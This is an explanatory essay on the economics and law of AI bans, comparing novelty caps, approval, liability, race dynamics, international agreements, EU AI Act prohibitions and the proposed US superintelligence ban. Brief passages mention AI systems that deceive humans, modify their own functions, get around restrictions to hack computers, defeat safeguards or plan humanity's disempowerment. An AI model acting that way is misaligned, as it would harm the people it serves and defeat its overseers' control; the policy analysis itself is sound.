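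Combining approval with the cap at 1.59 gives 163.3. With the cap at 2.16, it gives the optimum, 169.5, because the company builds up to the cap and the regulator makes the right decision about withdrawal.

Full liability also gives a total of 169.5 but divides it differently. The company pays for all the harm to households, so the households break even and the company keeps the whole 169.5. With the cap and approval, the company gains 203.4 and the households lose 33.9.

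If the company never has to pay more than its revenue, it chooses a novelty of 3.83 and welfare is 122.9. Adding compulsory testing lowers welfare to 90.3, because the test keeps the product from nearly everyone for half of its life, while the planner would have released it immediately.

The last column of the table shows how much of the possible improvement, from 33.4 to 169.5, each policy achieves.

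| Policy | Novelty | Welfare | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 3.71 | 33.4 | 0% |
| Ban above 4 | 3.71 | 33.4 | 0% |
| Limited liability with compulsory testing | 2.73 | 90.3 | 42% |
| Conditional approval | 3.97 | 115.0 | 60% |
| Limited liability | 3.83 | 122.9 | 66% |
| Cap at 2.16 | 2.16 | 143.7 | 81% |
| Cap at 1.59 | 1.59 | 153.1 | 88% |
| Cap at 1.59 with approval | 1.59 | 163.3 | 95% |
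| Cap at 2.16 with approval | 2.16 | 169.5 | 100% |
| Full liability | 2.16 | 169.5 | 100% |

The best cap alone does not achieve the social optimum, but it recovers about 88% of the possible gain. In this example, a legislator who could pass either a cap or conditional approval, but not both, should choose the cap.

Each measure adds to what the other achieves. Adding approval to the best cap, and loosening the cap to 2.16, raises welfare by 16.4. Adding the cap to approval raises it by 54.5. The cap alone gains 119.7 and approval alone gains 81.6, but together they gain only 136.1 because both reduce some of the same harm.

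### Which cap to choose

The right cap is 36% higher when the regulator can withdraw a harmful product, at 2.16 instead of 1.59. But the higher cap is risky if withdrawal might fail, for example because copies of the software keep circulating. If withdrawal fails completely, the higher cap gives 143.7 and the lower cap gives 153.1. If it works, they give 169.5 and 163.3. The higher cap is therefore the better of the two only if withdrawal has more than about a 60% chance of working.

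The company must also believe that the regulator will not give in once a forbidden algorithm exists. If the company built an algorithm with a novelty of 3.97 despite the cap of 2.16, the regulator would forgo an expected social benefit of 178.9 by refusing it. The company would gain 26.6 if the regulator gave in and applied only the approval rule, so a credible fine above that amount would keep the company at the cap.

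### Rarer and likelier harm

The 88% depends on the numbers chosen. The next table varies only the probability that the algorithm is harmful. The regulator sets the best cap for each probability, and the percentages are again shares of the possible gain.

| Probability of harm | No regulation | Best cap alone | Approval alone | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 198.4 | 215.2 (52%) | 225.5 (83%) | 230.9 |
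| 5% | 123.2 | 181.5 (75%) | 178.3 (71%) | 200.9 |
| 10% | 33.4 | 153.1 (88%) | 115.0 (60%) | 169.5 |
| 20% | −71.7 | 125.8 (96%) | 76.2 (72%) | 133.0 |

When harm is rare, the company's choice of novelty is closer to the planner's, and a small mistake in novelty reduces welfare only slightly. The company still sells the product whenever it turns out to be harmful, so failing to withdraw it becomes the more important mistake. As the probability of harm approaches zero, so does the cap's share of the possible gain. But there is also less to gain, since at a 2% probability society gets 86% of the best possible welfare without any regulation.

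At 20%, the unregulated product does more harm than good. A ban on algorithms with negative expected social value now makes the company reduce novelty from 3.14 to 2.70. But society only breaks even at that level, so the ban achieves 35% of the possible gain, compared with 96% for the best cap.

Approval also does better at 20% than at 10% because the testing rule acts as a loose cap on novelty, an effect separate from withdrawal. The regulator would require a test for any algorithm with a novelty above 2.92, so the company stops at exactly 2.92 to avoid losing the first period's revenue.

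### Faster learning

The ranking also depends on how soon people discover the harm. In the next case, the probability of harm is again 10%, but the second period has 90% of the weight instead of half. This might describe a product whose effects become clear a few months into a life of several years.

The best cap alone still gives 153.1, because the company sells in both periods whatever happens, so it doesn't matter when the first period ends. The optimum rises to 206.3, because a planner can now avoid most of the damage from a bad outcome. The cap therefore achieves only 69% of the possible gain, while conditional approval alone gives 201.5, or 97% of the possible gain. Limited liability with compulsory testing did badly when the test took half of the product's life, but it now achieves 95%.

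With 90% of the weight on the second period, the planner prefers a novelty of 3.48, only slightly below the 3.71 that the company would choose without regulation. A cap therefore adds little once the regulator controls withdrawal.

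## Harm before release, rival developers and other countries

So far, we have assumed that an algorithm harms people only after its release, that a single developer builds it, and that everyone it affects lives in one country. None of these assumptions is true of the leading AI systems. Harm before release strengthens the case for banning development. Rival developers weaken some of the alternatives to a ban, and foreign developers make one government's ban less effective.

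### Harm before release

In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, external harm depends on the number of users, so an algorithm without users harms nobody. A company can build an algorithm, study it in private and cancel it without harming outsiders. In practice, a system can cause harm without being released, and release rules do not cover that harm. Thieves may copy the system before its launch, or a test may go wrong on a computer connected to the internet. A company may also use the system in its own business for months before selling it, or never sell it at all.

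Harm before release matters most for the novel projects that looked attractive because a planner could test them first. In the earlier example of a country of 100 people, a planner that could drop harmful products before release preferred a bolder project worth 10 on average to a modest one worth 5, although the bolder project's bad outcome was four times as harmful. Suppose that a fraction x of the harm occurs before release. Each project turns out badly half the time, so the modest one is worth 5 − 50x on average and the bolder one 10 − 200x. The modest project becomes the better choice once x exceeds about 3.3%. Above 5%, the bolder project is worse than building nothing, and above 10% the modest one is too.

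Conditional approval doesn't correct the developer's choice between the two projects. The developer bears only a hundredth of the harm that gets out, so it prefers the bolder project however large x is. In the model, limited liability never exceeds revenue from the same period, so the developer owes nothing before the first sale. Full liability would work only if the company could pay. A cap on novelty or expected harm requires no payment and applies before the work begins. This is the strongest argument for banning development itself, not just release.

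Theft also makes harm irreversible, because a regulator can order a developer to withdraw its product but cannot make a thief delete a copy. The case in which release is final then applies.

Familiar systems can also cause harm before release. If a company gives a familiar model internet access during a test, the model might damage other people's websites. Cutting off internet access would prevent this damage, but a cap on new designs would not.

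A strict release rule could even encourage internal use, if a company that cannot sell a system can still profit from using it. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Sukwoong Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to use AI internally and how much to spend on security. Wider use makes a break-in more likely and more damaging. If the AI's capability is 4, the firm's readiness to use it is 1 and the loss parameter is 1, Choi's formulas imply that the firm will deploy the AI at a scale of 2 and expect a profit of 2. If a break-in costs outsiders 1.25 times as much as it costs the firm, outsiders expect to lose 5, and society would be best off if the firm did not use the AI at all.

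Choi finds that firms can reduce this damage by limiting what the AI can access. But in a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, which Choi cites, 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. The survey covers organisations that use AI, so it doesn't show how carefully developers guard their unreleased models. Governments could require isolated test computers, better protection against theft, limits on internal use and prompt reports of accidents. Where such rules work, they sacrifice less than a ban does. A ban is more useful if a system might defeat the safeguards, or if a regulator can't tell whether a company is following the rules.

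### When the worst outcome is extinction

Guerreiro and colleagues allow for catastrophes, but they measure every harm in money and count only the average harm. This doesn't work for extinction. Suppose each person values their own life at $10 million. By this measure, a developer that counted only its own death would release a product certain to kill everyone, as long as the product brought in more than $10 million. No sensible developer would do this, because it wouldn't survive to spend the money.

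The economist Charles Jones (2024) treats the choice more realistically in *The AI Dilemma*. In his simplest model, society uses a powerful AI for some number of years and then stops. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as

v < g/δ,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones sets v at 6 to begin with, g at 10% and δ at 1%, so society should stop when v reaches 10.

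As AI makes people richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on their risk aversion, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before if risk aversion is 1, and less if it is higher.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
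|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Even unlimited wealth would not justify much more risk for cautious people. With the same starting values and a risk aversion of 2, a person would refuse a single gamble for infinite consumption if the chance of extinction exceeded one in seven. Jones finds that people should accept more risk if AI would also help them live longer, because they would then be weighing the risk of dying against the chance of a longer life.

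These results could justify either decades of AI use or an early ban. The best period of use also depends on the yearly risk. At a risk aversion of 2, halving that risk extends the period from 4.5 years to 11. To apply Jones's rule, a government would have to estimate a risk that nobody has measured and decide on everyone's behalf how cautious to be.

People may also want to stop AI because they expect to lose income. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Andrew Chen (2026) of the US Federal Reserve Board studies households that cannot insure themselves against this loss. AI agents generated most of the paper.

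In its example, there is a 1% chance each year of a breakthrough that raises total consumption by half. Households currently receive 70% of consumption. After a breakthrough, there is a 70% chance that they receive all of it and a 30% chance that their share falls to 35%, which would reduce their consumption by a quarter. They can't protect themselves by buying shares in the companies that would gain, because those companies are private. Stopping AI would permanently reduce their consumption by 1%. With a risk aversion of 10, they choose to stop it, even though total consumption would rise in either case. If they could insure themselves, their consumption would rise by half whatever happened, and they would allow the breakthrough.

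Chen warns in the preface that the general result is incorrect as written, and holds only without the chance of extinction that the AI agents included. The example has the same problem, but without extinction the households would still stop AI, and would give up as much as 1.2% of their consumption to do so. This requires high risk aversion. Below a value of about 5, they would welcome the breakthrough even without insurance, and Chen's main share-price calculations use a value of 4.

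Compensation would be a better response to this problem than a ban, because it would let everyone gain. In another of Chen's examples, a breakthrough multiplies total consumption by ten but halves households' consumption. A 30% tax on the winners, with 27% of the money wasted, would leave households with 3.5 times their original consumption. But if households don't trust the government to pay them after the breakthrough, they may sensibly support a ban that makes society as a whole poorer.

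### How rivals bring release forward

A developer that waits for test results loses some income, and if it has rivals, it may also lose its place in the market. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product immediately or test it first. In the model, a firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market later, for example because data from its users improves the product or because customers find switching inconvenient.

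Suppose there is a 40% chance that the firms' products share a dangerous flaw, and that a test would certainly find it. A firm that serves the whole market earns 1 in each of two periods if its product is safe. If the product is flawed, the firm loses 2 in the first period and then withdraws it. Firms that release together split the gains and losses equally. The table gives one firm's expected profit for two sizes of first-mover advantage.

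| Later market share of the first firm | Both wait | Only this firm releases early | Only its rival releases early | Both release early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

With a 90% share at stake, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip the test and earn 0.20 each, although each would earn 0.30 if both waited. With a 70% share, each firm would release early if the other did, but not otherwise. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

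The example also shows why full liability may no longer achieve the social optimum. Suppose the firms' payment of 2 covers all the harm, and buyers get no benefit beyond the price they pay. Society then gains 0.6 if both firms wait and 0.4 if both release early. With a 90% share at stake, both release early even though they pay for all the harm. A developer without rivals would wait. A compulsory test makes both firms wait because neither can get ahead by skipping it. Both would also wait if a flaw cost the firms 3 instead of 2.

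Choi and colleagues find that, with perfect tests, a race is more likely when the products share the same risks. Being first is valuable to a firm only if its rival's product also turns out to be safe, because otherwise the firm would have the later market to itself anyway. A novelty cap that keeps every developer close to existing designs might therefore encourage races among the products it allows.

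Rivals don't always hurry each other. If tests reveal little, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and learn from what happens. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that later entrants can copy research and learn what customers want, so being first may not be an advantage. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing race models for concentrating on winner-takes-all markets.

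Developers can still race when the prize is not worth the danger. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) studies players who choose how many restrictions to place on a technology that might destroy them. The players remain reckless even if they value winning much less than they fear destruction, as long as recklessness gives them a large competitive advantage. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find that firms race to build human-level AI when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving it has a negative expected value. They also find that mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments by firms can help in some circumstances.

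### Standards, delays and agreements

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) reports that when firms are racing, a government can achieve the optimum by setting a minimum quality standard, while making every firm wait can lead them to release worse products.

The result for standards makes sense if all the firms want to release too early. Suppose the planner would release a product after 18 months of work, and the race makes firms release it after 12. If the law requires the quality that takes 18 months to reach, no firm can release earlier, and fear of losing its lead keeps each firm from waiting longer. A novelty cap worked for a single developer for the same reason. The argument fails if firms can meet the standard by neglecting something the regulator doesn't measure.

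The result for delays needs a stronger assumption, that a product's quality cannot improve after it is announced. In the paper, firms race to announce a product before the compulsory wait begins. With a six-month delay, the public waits 18 months for a product with 12 months of work in it. If firms can keep fixing the product while they wait, or if the regulator uses the time to test it, the delay may do some good. The result therefore counts against delays that freeze a finished design, but not against every pause.

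Firms could also agree to wait. In the example with a 90% share, both would gain from such an agreement, but each could earn another 0.04 by breaking it. A firm that kept its word while the other released early would be left with 0.06. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation is more likely when firms trust each other, have little to gain from cheating and little to lose if someone else cheats. Competition law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust investigations may discourage companies from joint safety tests, even clearly beneficial ones. A law that imposes the same test on everyone avoids both problems.

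Safety rules help in only some races. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers can work faster by ignoring precautions, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, rules help when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers take precautions voluntarily. Below it, the benefits of speed in the model outweigh the risk, so rules reduce welfare. But the disasters in this model hurt only the developers taking part. If they also hurt the public, rules would become worthwhile at a lower level of risk.

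### What a regulator can learn from rivals

Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, find that competition between firms can leave a regulator knowing less, even though the regulator might hope that rivals would expose each other's dangerous products.

In this model, an established firm already sells a product, and a regulator decides whether to allow a new technology. Every firm knows how good each new product would be, but the regulator has only the firms' recommendations. If the established firm has no rivals, it recommends the technology only when its new product would be better than its old one. The regulator wants the same thing, so it can follow the firm's advice.

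When it has rivals, the established firm supports the technology only if it expects to win the new market, so it keeps quiet about a better product that would put it out of business. The newcomers earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology, so they recommend it whether it is good or harmful, and the regulator learns nothing about its quality from them.

Suppose each firm's new product has a 50% chance of being better than the existing one, and the regulator is so worried about harm that it normally forbids the technology. The chance that the regulator receives a recommendation it can trust is 50% with one firm, 37.5% with two and about 10% with ten, even though the chance that at least one of the ten products is better is 99.9%. The regulator therefore rejects more good products as competition grows. A regulator that normally approves new technology instead approves more harmful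 products, because competition makes it less likely to find out that a particular product is harmful.

A ban is harder to set correctly because the developers who know most about the benefits and risks also have money at stake. Callander and Li give the example of FM radio in the 1930s. The established company RCA told the US regulator that FM would interfere with AM stations and television, and the resulting restrictions delayed FM for more than a decade. An AI company might similarly support a cap because it would stop a rival's new design.

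Callander and Li limit their result to innovations that are hard to reverse and that nobody can test on a small scale. A regulator with hard evidence from a test no longer has to rely on what firms choose to tell it, so competition strengthens the case for compulsory testing where testing is possible. A ban may still be necessary for innovations that nobody can test, but the regulator will have more trouble deciding what to forbid.

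### When developers can move abroad

Guerreiro and colleagues analyse one country but say international cooperation is essential when AI does harm across borders. They cite a 2026 manuscript by Chen Lian and Andreas Schaab on how competition between countries affects each government's reasons to regulate.

A government that counts only its own citizens will accept too much risk from a company that sells to the whole world, because its country receives all the profit but suffers only part of the harm. Under the 2023 model's formula for a developer with some concern for others, a country with 4% of the world's people would tolerate about 25 times as much harm as a planner for the whole world. Countries that only buy the product, like the households in the one-country model, would be better off without it.

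A national ban, such as the proposed American ban on superintelligence, may also move the work abroad. Suppose 100 people are split equally between two countries, and one company in each country could build the same product. Worldwide sales bring in 10, which the two companies would share if both countries allowed the product. The harm falls on people in both countries wherever the company is based. The table shows one country's gain or loss at two levels of harm.

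| Harm to each person | Both ban | Only this country allows it | Only the other allows it | Both allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 2.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −40 | −50 | −45 |

At the lower level of harm, each country is better off allowing the product whatever the other does, so both allow it and both lose. If one country alone banned it, that country would lose 5 more, because it would give up its share of the revenue and still suffer all the harm. The countries therefore need an agreement to ban the product, though each would gain by breaking it.

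At the higher level of harm, neither country would want to allow the product if the other banned it, because the harm to its own citizens would exceed the revenue. But if one country expects the other to allow it, it does better by allowing it too. An agreement could then succeed by reassuring each government that the other will ban the product. So a ban on extremely dangerous systems may be easier to sustain than a ban on moderately harmful ones.

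This holds only if governments agree that the danger is extreme and don't want the technology for other reasons. If being the only country with the system brought a military advantage worth more than 40, each would again want to build it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how governments that see AI as an arms race remove rules at home and engage only weakly in international talks, while all professing support for responsible AI. It also questions whether giving up regulation to win the race would make a country much safer.

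A single government has more influence over sales than over foreign research. A country with many customers can ban sales of a product even if its developer is based abroad. If half of the users live in that country and harm is proportional to the number of users, the ban halves the harm. ProMarket explains that companies sometimes adopt the strictest country's standard everywhere because making several versions costs too much. This is called the "Brussels effect", after the home of the EU's institutions. It may spread a testing requirement around the world, but it is less likely to stop a company from developing a system abroad for internal use or for customers elsewhere.

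### Checking an agreed ban

Countries may find a shared ban easier to verify than shared release standards. To enforce a standard, they must agree on how to test a system, what the results mean and how much harm to accept. To check a ban on very large training projects, inspectors could look for big data centres, heavy electricity use and large purchases of specialised chips, and countries would not have to agree on whether a particular system was safe.

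Development is easier to hide than a release. A data centre looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden system or running permitted ones. If developers learn to build the same system with less computing power, inspectors will also have to search smaller sites. Governments may refuse to admit foreign inspectors for fear of exposing military or commercial secrets.

The more a country could gain by cheating, the more reliable the inspections need to be. At the lower level of harm in the table, a country that secretly builds the product gains 2.5 if nobody notices, but loses 2.5 if discovery ends the agreement and both countries then allow the product. It will therefore comply only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. At the higher level, a country would cheat only if it thought there was more than an 89% chance that the other was already cheating, so even weak inspections could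 be enough. If cheating brought a large military advantage, inspections would need to be much stronger.

Release standards avoid some of these difficulties but cannot prevent harm from systems that developers never release. An agreement meant to prevent that harm would have to let inspectors into laboratories, whether it banned development or only required safeguards.

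## What actual prohibitions forbid

In the economic models, a ban limits what developers may build. The European Union bans selling, supplying or using certain kinds of AI, but not developing them. A bill before the US Congress would ban development as well. The table shows which acts each rule covers and includes California's law on advanced models for comparison.

| Rule | Status | Development | Release or sale | Use |
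|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on listed practices | In force since February 2025 | Not covered | Forbidden, with one exception | Forbidden |
| EU ban on nudification and child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| California's frontier AI law | Took effect in January 2026 | Allowed | Allowed, with a published report | Allowed |

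### The European bans

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists the practices the EU prohibits. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the article covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Article 2(8), which ETO AGORA reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a system reaches the market or enters service, but doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions. A company may therefore build a social scoring system and study it in its laboratory, and it breaks the ban only when it supplies or uses the system.

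A ban on sale can still discourage development, because few companies will pay to build a product they cannot sell. The ban discourages them less if they can sell the product elsewhere. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home.

Companies might also use a prohibited system themselves. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use, so Apollo Research, a safety organisation, argues that the Act applies once a company deploys a system internally. It presents this reading as arguable, not settled law. Even if it is right, the bans would not cover thefts and accidents during laboratory research.

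The EU AI Act defines its prohibitions by what a system does, so a very simple program can be banned while a radically new language model may be allowed. The prohibitions include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases. This approach avoids using novelty as a measure of danger, which isn't always accurate, but it covers only the dangers that lawmakers have already listed.

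Some of the bans also require a judgement about harm. Manipulative AI is illegal only if it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so a regulator has to estimate the harm much as it would under a limit on expected harm. The Act forbids police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, but companies may still sell the technology.

The maximum fine for breaking an Article 5 ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, about a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement, and responsibility was split among many national bodies. The lack of cases could mean that companies are obeying the bans or that nobody is checking.

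### The nudification ban

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added to the list of prohibitions. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new bans cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudifier" apps, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records that the bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, confirms that they cover the same three acts as the older bans.

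For an app with no other purpose, a simple ban comes close to the social optimum. The external harm falls on the person in the picture, and everyone knows about it before any test. If the planner would never release such an app, whatever its quality, the planner has no reason to test it and never has to decide whether to withdraw it. A ban on sale and use then leaves no testing gap or release gap.

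A general image editor is harder to judge because most of its uses are harmless. Lawmakers had to decide which changes to a picture count as manipulation. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, altering existing material doesn't count if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of the sexual activity, so brightening an existing photograph would presumably be legal.

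This ban also shows that a list of prohibitions can lag years behind a known harm. DeepNude, an early nudifier app, appeared in 2019. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus in November 2025 didn't mention such apps, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a ban on them in March 2026. The ban began to apply just nine months later. EDRi considers this process rushed and argues that lawmakers should have used the Act's procedure for reviewing the list.

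### Tests and withdrawal in Europe

The EU's AI Act combines bans with regulatory sandboxes, but it resembles the two-stage approval that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend less closely than they suggest. In their policy the regulator can require a test, while Articles 57 and 60, which they cite as the Act's testing provisions, mostly let companies ask for one.

Under Article 57, every member state must provide at least one sandbox, where a company can develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before releasing it. The authority can stop a test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. Companies that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act, but remain liable for damage to others. The protection from fines may attract a company unsure whether its product is legal, but it gives little to a developer in the testing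 gap, which can stay out of the sandbox. The Omnibus also postponed the sandboxes, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* notes.

Article 60 covers real-world tests outside a sandbox. The law firm WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) explains that companies may run such tests on certain high-risk systems, including those for education, employment and critical infrastructure, after submitting a plan to the national authority. The plan must describe the people the test will involve. In the 2024 text, a test may last six months and can be extended once for another six.

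Because the authority must approve the plan, it can object to a test that is too large, whereas a novelty cap can't block a test because of its size. Where national law allows it, a plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within thirty days. Participants must normally give informed consent, but that doesn't protect outsiders. A trial of a hiring tool, for example, might harm the job prospects of people who never agreed to take part. EDRi says the Omnibus weakened or complicated the safeguards for sandboxes and real-world testing.

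Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires companies to test high-risk systems before selling them, usually against measures the companies choose themselves. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, companies also certify their own compliance. These duties have not yet begun, because the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and, according to Orrick, to August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover.

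Exempting some products from tests is sensible. Rebelo told Kellogg Insight that testing every trivial change would be like repeating a clinical trial after changing the colour of an aspirin. But the planner would exempt products based on their expected harm, whereas the Act does so mainly based on their use. Article 9 therefore requires no test for a risky product outside the high-risk categories, but may require one for a harmless update to a product inside them.

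The power to withdraw products is directly relevant to the release gap. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a dangerous system in breach of the Act can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. Under Article 82, the authority can also require a company to remove the danger from a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. For general-purpose models, the technology behind chatbots, Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

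These powers let authorities act on harm that appears after release, but they don't close the release gap. The planner would withdraw any product whose total harm exceeded its total benefit, while the Act's powers over AI systems cover only risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and, for high-risk systems, some other public interests. A steady increase in political hostility might be hard to fit into these categories.

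Article 82 doesn't apply to products outside the high-risk categories, and most of them have few duties under the Act, so an authority may find no breach that would justify an order under Article 79. Rebelo's worry about supposedly low-risk systems applies to these products. Other EU laws, such as those on consumer products or social media, might still give an authority grounds to act.

### The proposed American ban on superintelligence

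Guerreiro and colleagues describe the United States as relying mostly on liability after harm occurs. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would break sharply with that approach. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

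The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy such systems. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

A second prohibition covers less capable systems. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Internal deployment would count too. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according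 to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that these traits already describe existing AI. The bill's sponsors said when they announced it that today's models can automate research and get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. People might disagree about whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill sets no minimum for automating it. Deception seems an even broader trait, since most chatbots can write a convincing lie.

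This is a good objection to the idea that the bill would affect only imaginary future machines. It doesn't show that the ban would be too strict, because any cap that has an effect must forbid something developers want to build. It is harder to tell whether society would be better off without the systems the traits describe, and the bill contains no comparison of their benefits and harms.

Another weakness of the traits is that a real company may learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas a developer in the 2023 model knows how novel its design is before it starts. A company that discovered a forbidden trait would already possess a forbidden system. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so companies would have a reason to avoid building systems that might turn out to have a forbidden trait. They might also avoid testing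 for the traits, because a test could produce evidence against them. The new department would therefore need to run its own tests.

A limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to apply in advance, though it is a weak measure of novelty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI causing human extinction. They want to halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications available.

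Despite its name, the American bill contains more than a ban. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also monitor leading systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. The bill would therefore cover every decision about advanced AI that a novelty cap leaves to the developer. How well it worked would depend on rules the department has yet to write, and it would not cover less advanced products.

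*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in Congress. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Casar now wants the next Congress to consider a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. *Reason* points out that the current bill uses this term once and never defines it.

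In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would similarly prohibit the development of superintelligence and restrict its precursors. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it in Parliament as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### State laws on advanced models

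American states have so far preferred disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach.

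California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Each company decides in its own framework how much of that risk is acceptable, and the state can punish it for breaking its own rules. The law helps if a company sets a careful limit and is later tempted to ignore it, but a company that openly sets a limit far above the planner's can obey the law and leave both the testing gap and the release gap as wide as before.

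Congress may replace some of these laws. A bipartisan group in the House has drafted the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override some state rules, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

### Anthropic's restricted release

Companies sometimes limit a release without any law requiring it. When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their model, many people thought it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about the dangers to society. They now respond with the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

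The organisations were supposed to use the AI model to secure their software. In the economic model, by contrast, a test reveals the harm but does not reduce it. If defenders repair flaws before attackers get similar tools, a later public release does less damage, so a restricted release can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything new about the AI.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The 2023 economic model allows only full sale or withdrawal. In practice, a company can often remove part of the danger and keep most of the benefit, which makes an early test more valuable than the economic model implies.

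The case shows that a leading developer will sometimes delay a wide release, but not that developers do so as often as society would want. To find that out, someone would have to count the other releases that the planner would have tested first because of their expected harm, and check how many of them the companies tested. If companies restricted one of twenty such releases, the public would hear about that one and might never learn that the others needed a test.

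Companies also have unusually strong reasons to take hacking seriously. Victims notice a break-in, investigators may trace it to a particular model, and the company's own computers are at risk. A gradual rise in fraud or political hostility is harder to trace to one product, so a company that restricted a hacking tool might still release a harmful recommendation system to everyone.

### The argument over simple bans

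Supporters of bans don't trust companies to decide when their own products are safe. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

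Bans can also be clear and complete. Casar says Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". Rebelo thinks bans are not enough but accepts their main advantage: "you just completely eliminate a class of risk". When a ban has no exceptions to negotiate, a company has less opportunity to win approval with misleading evidence.

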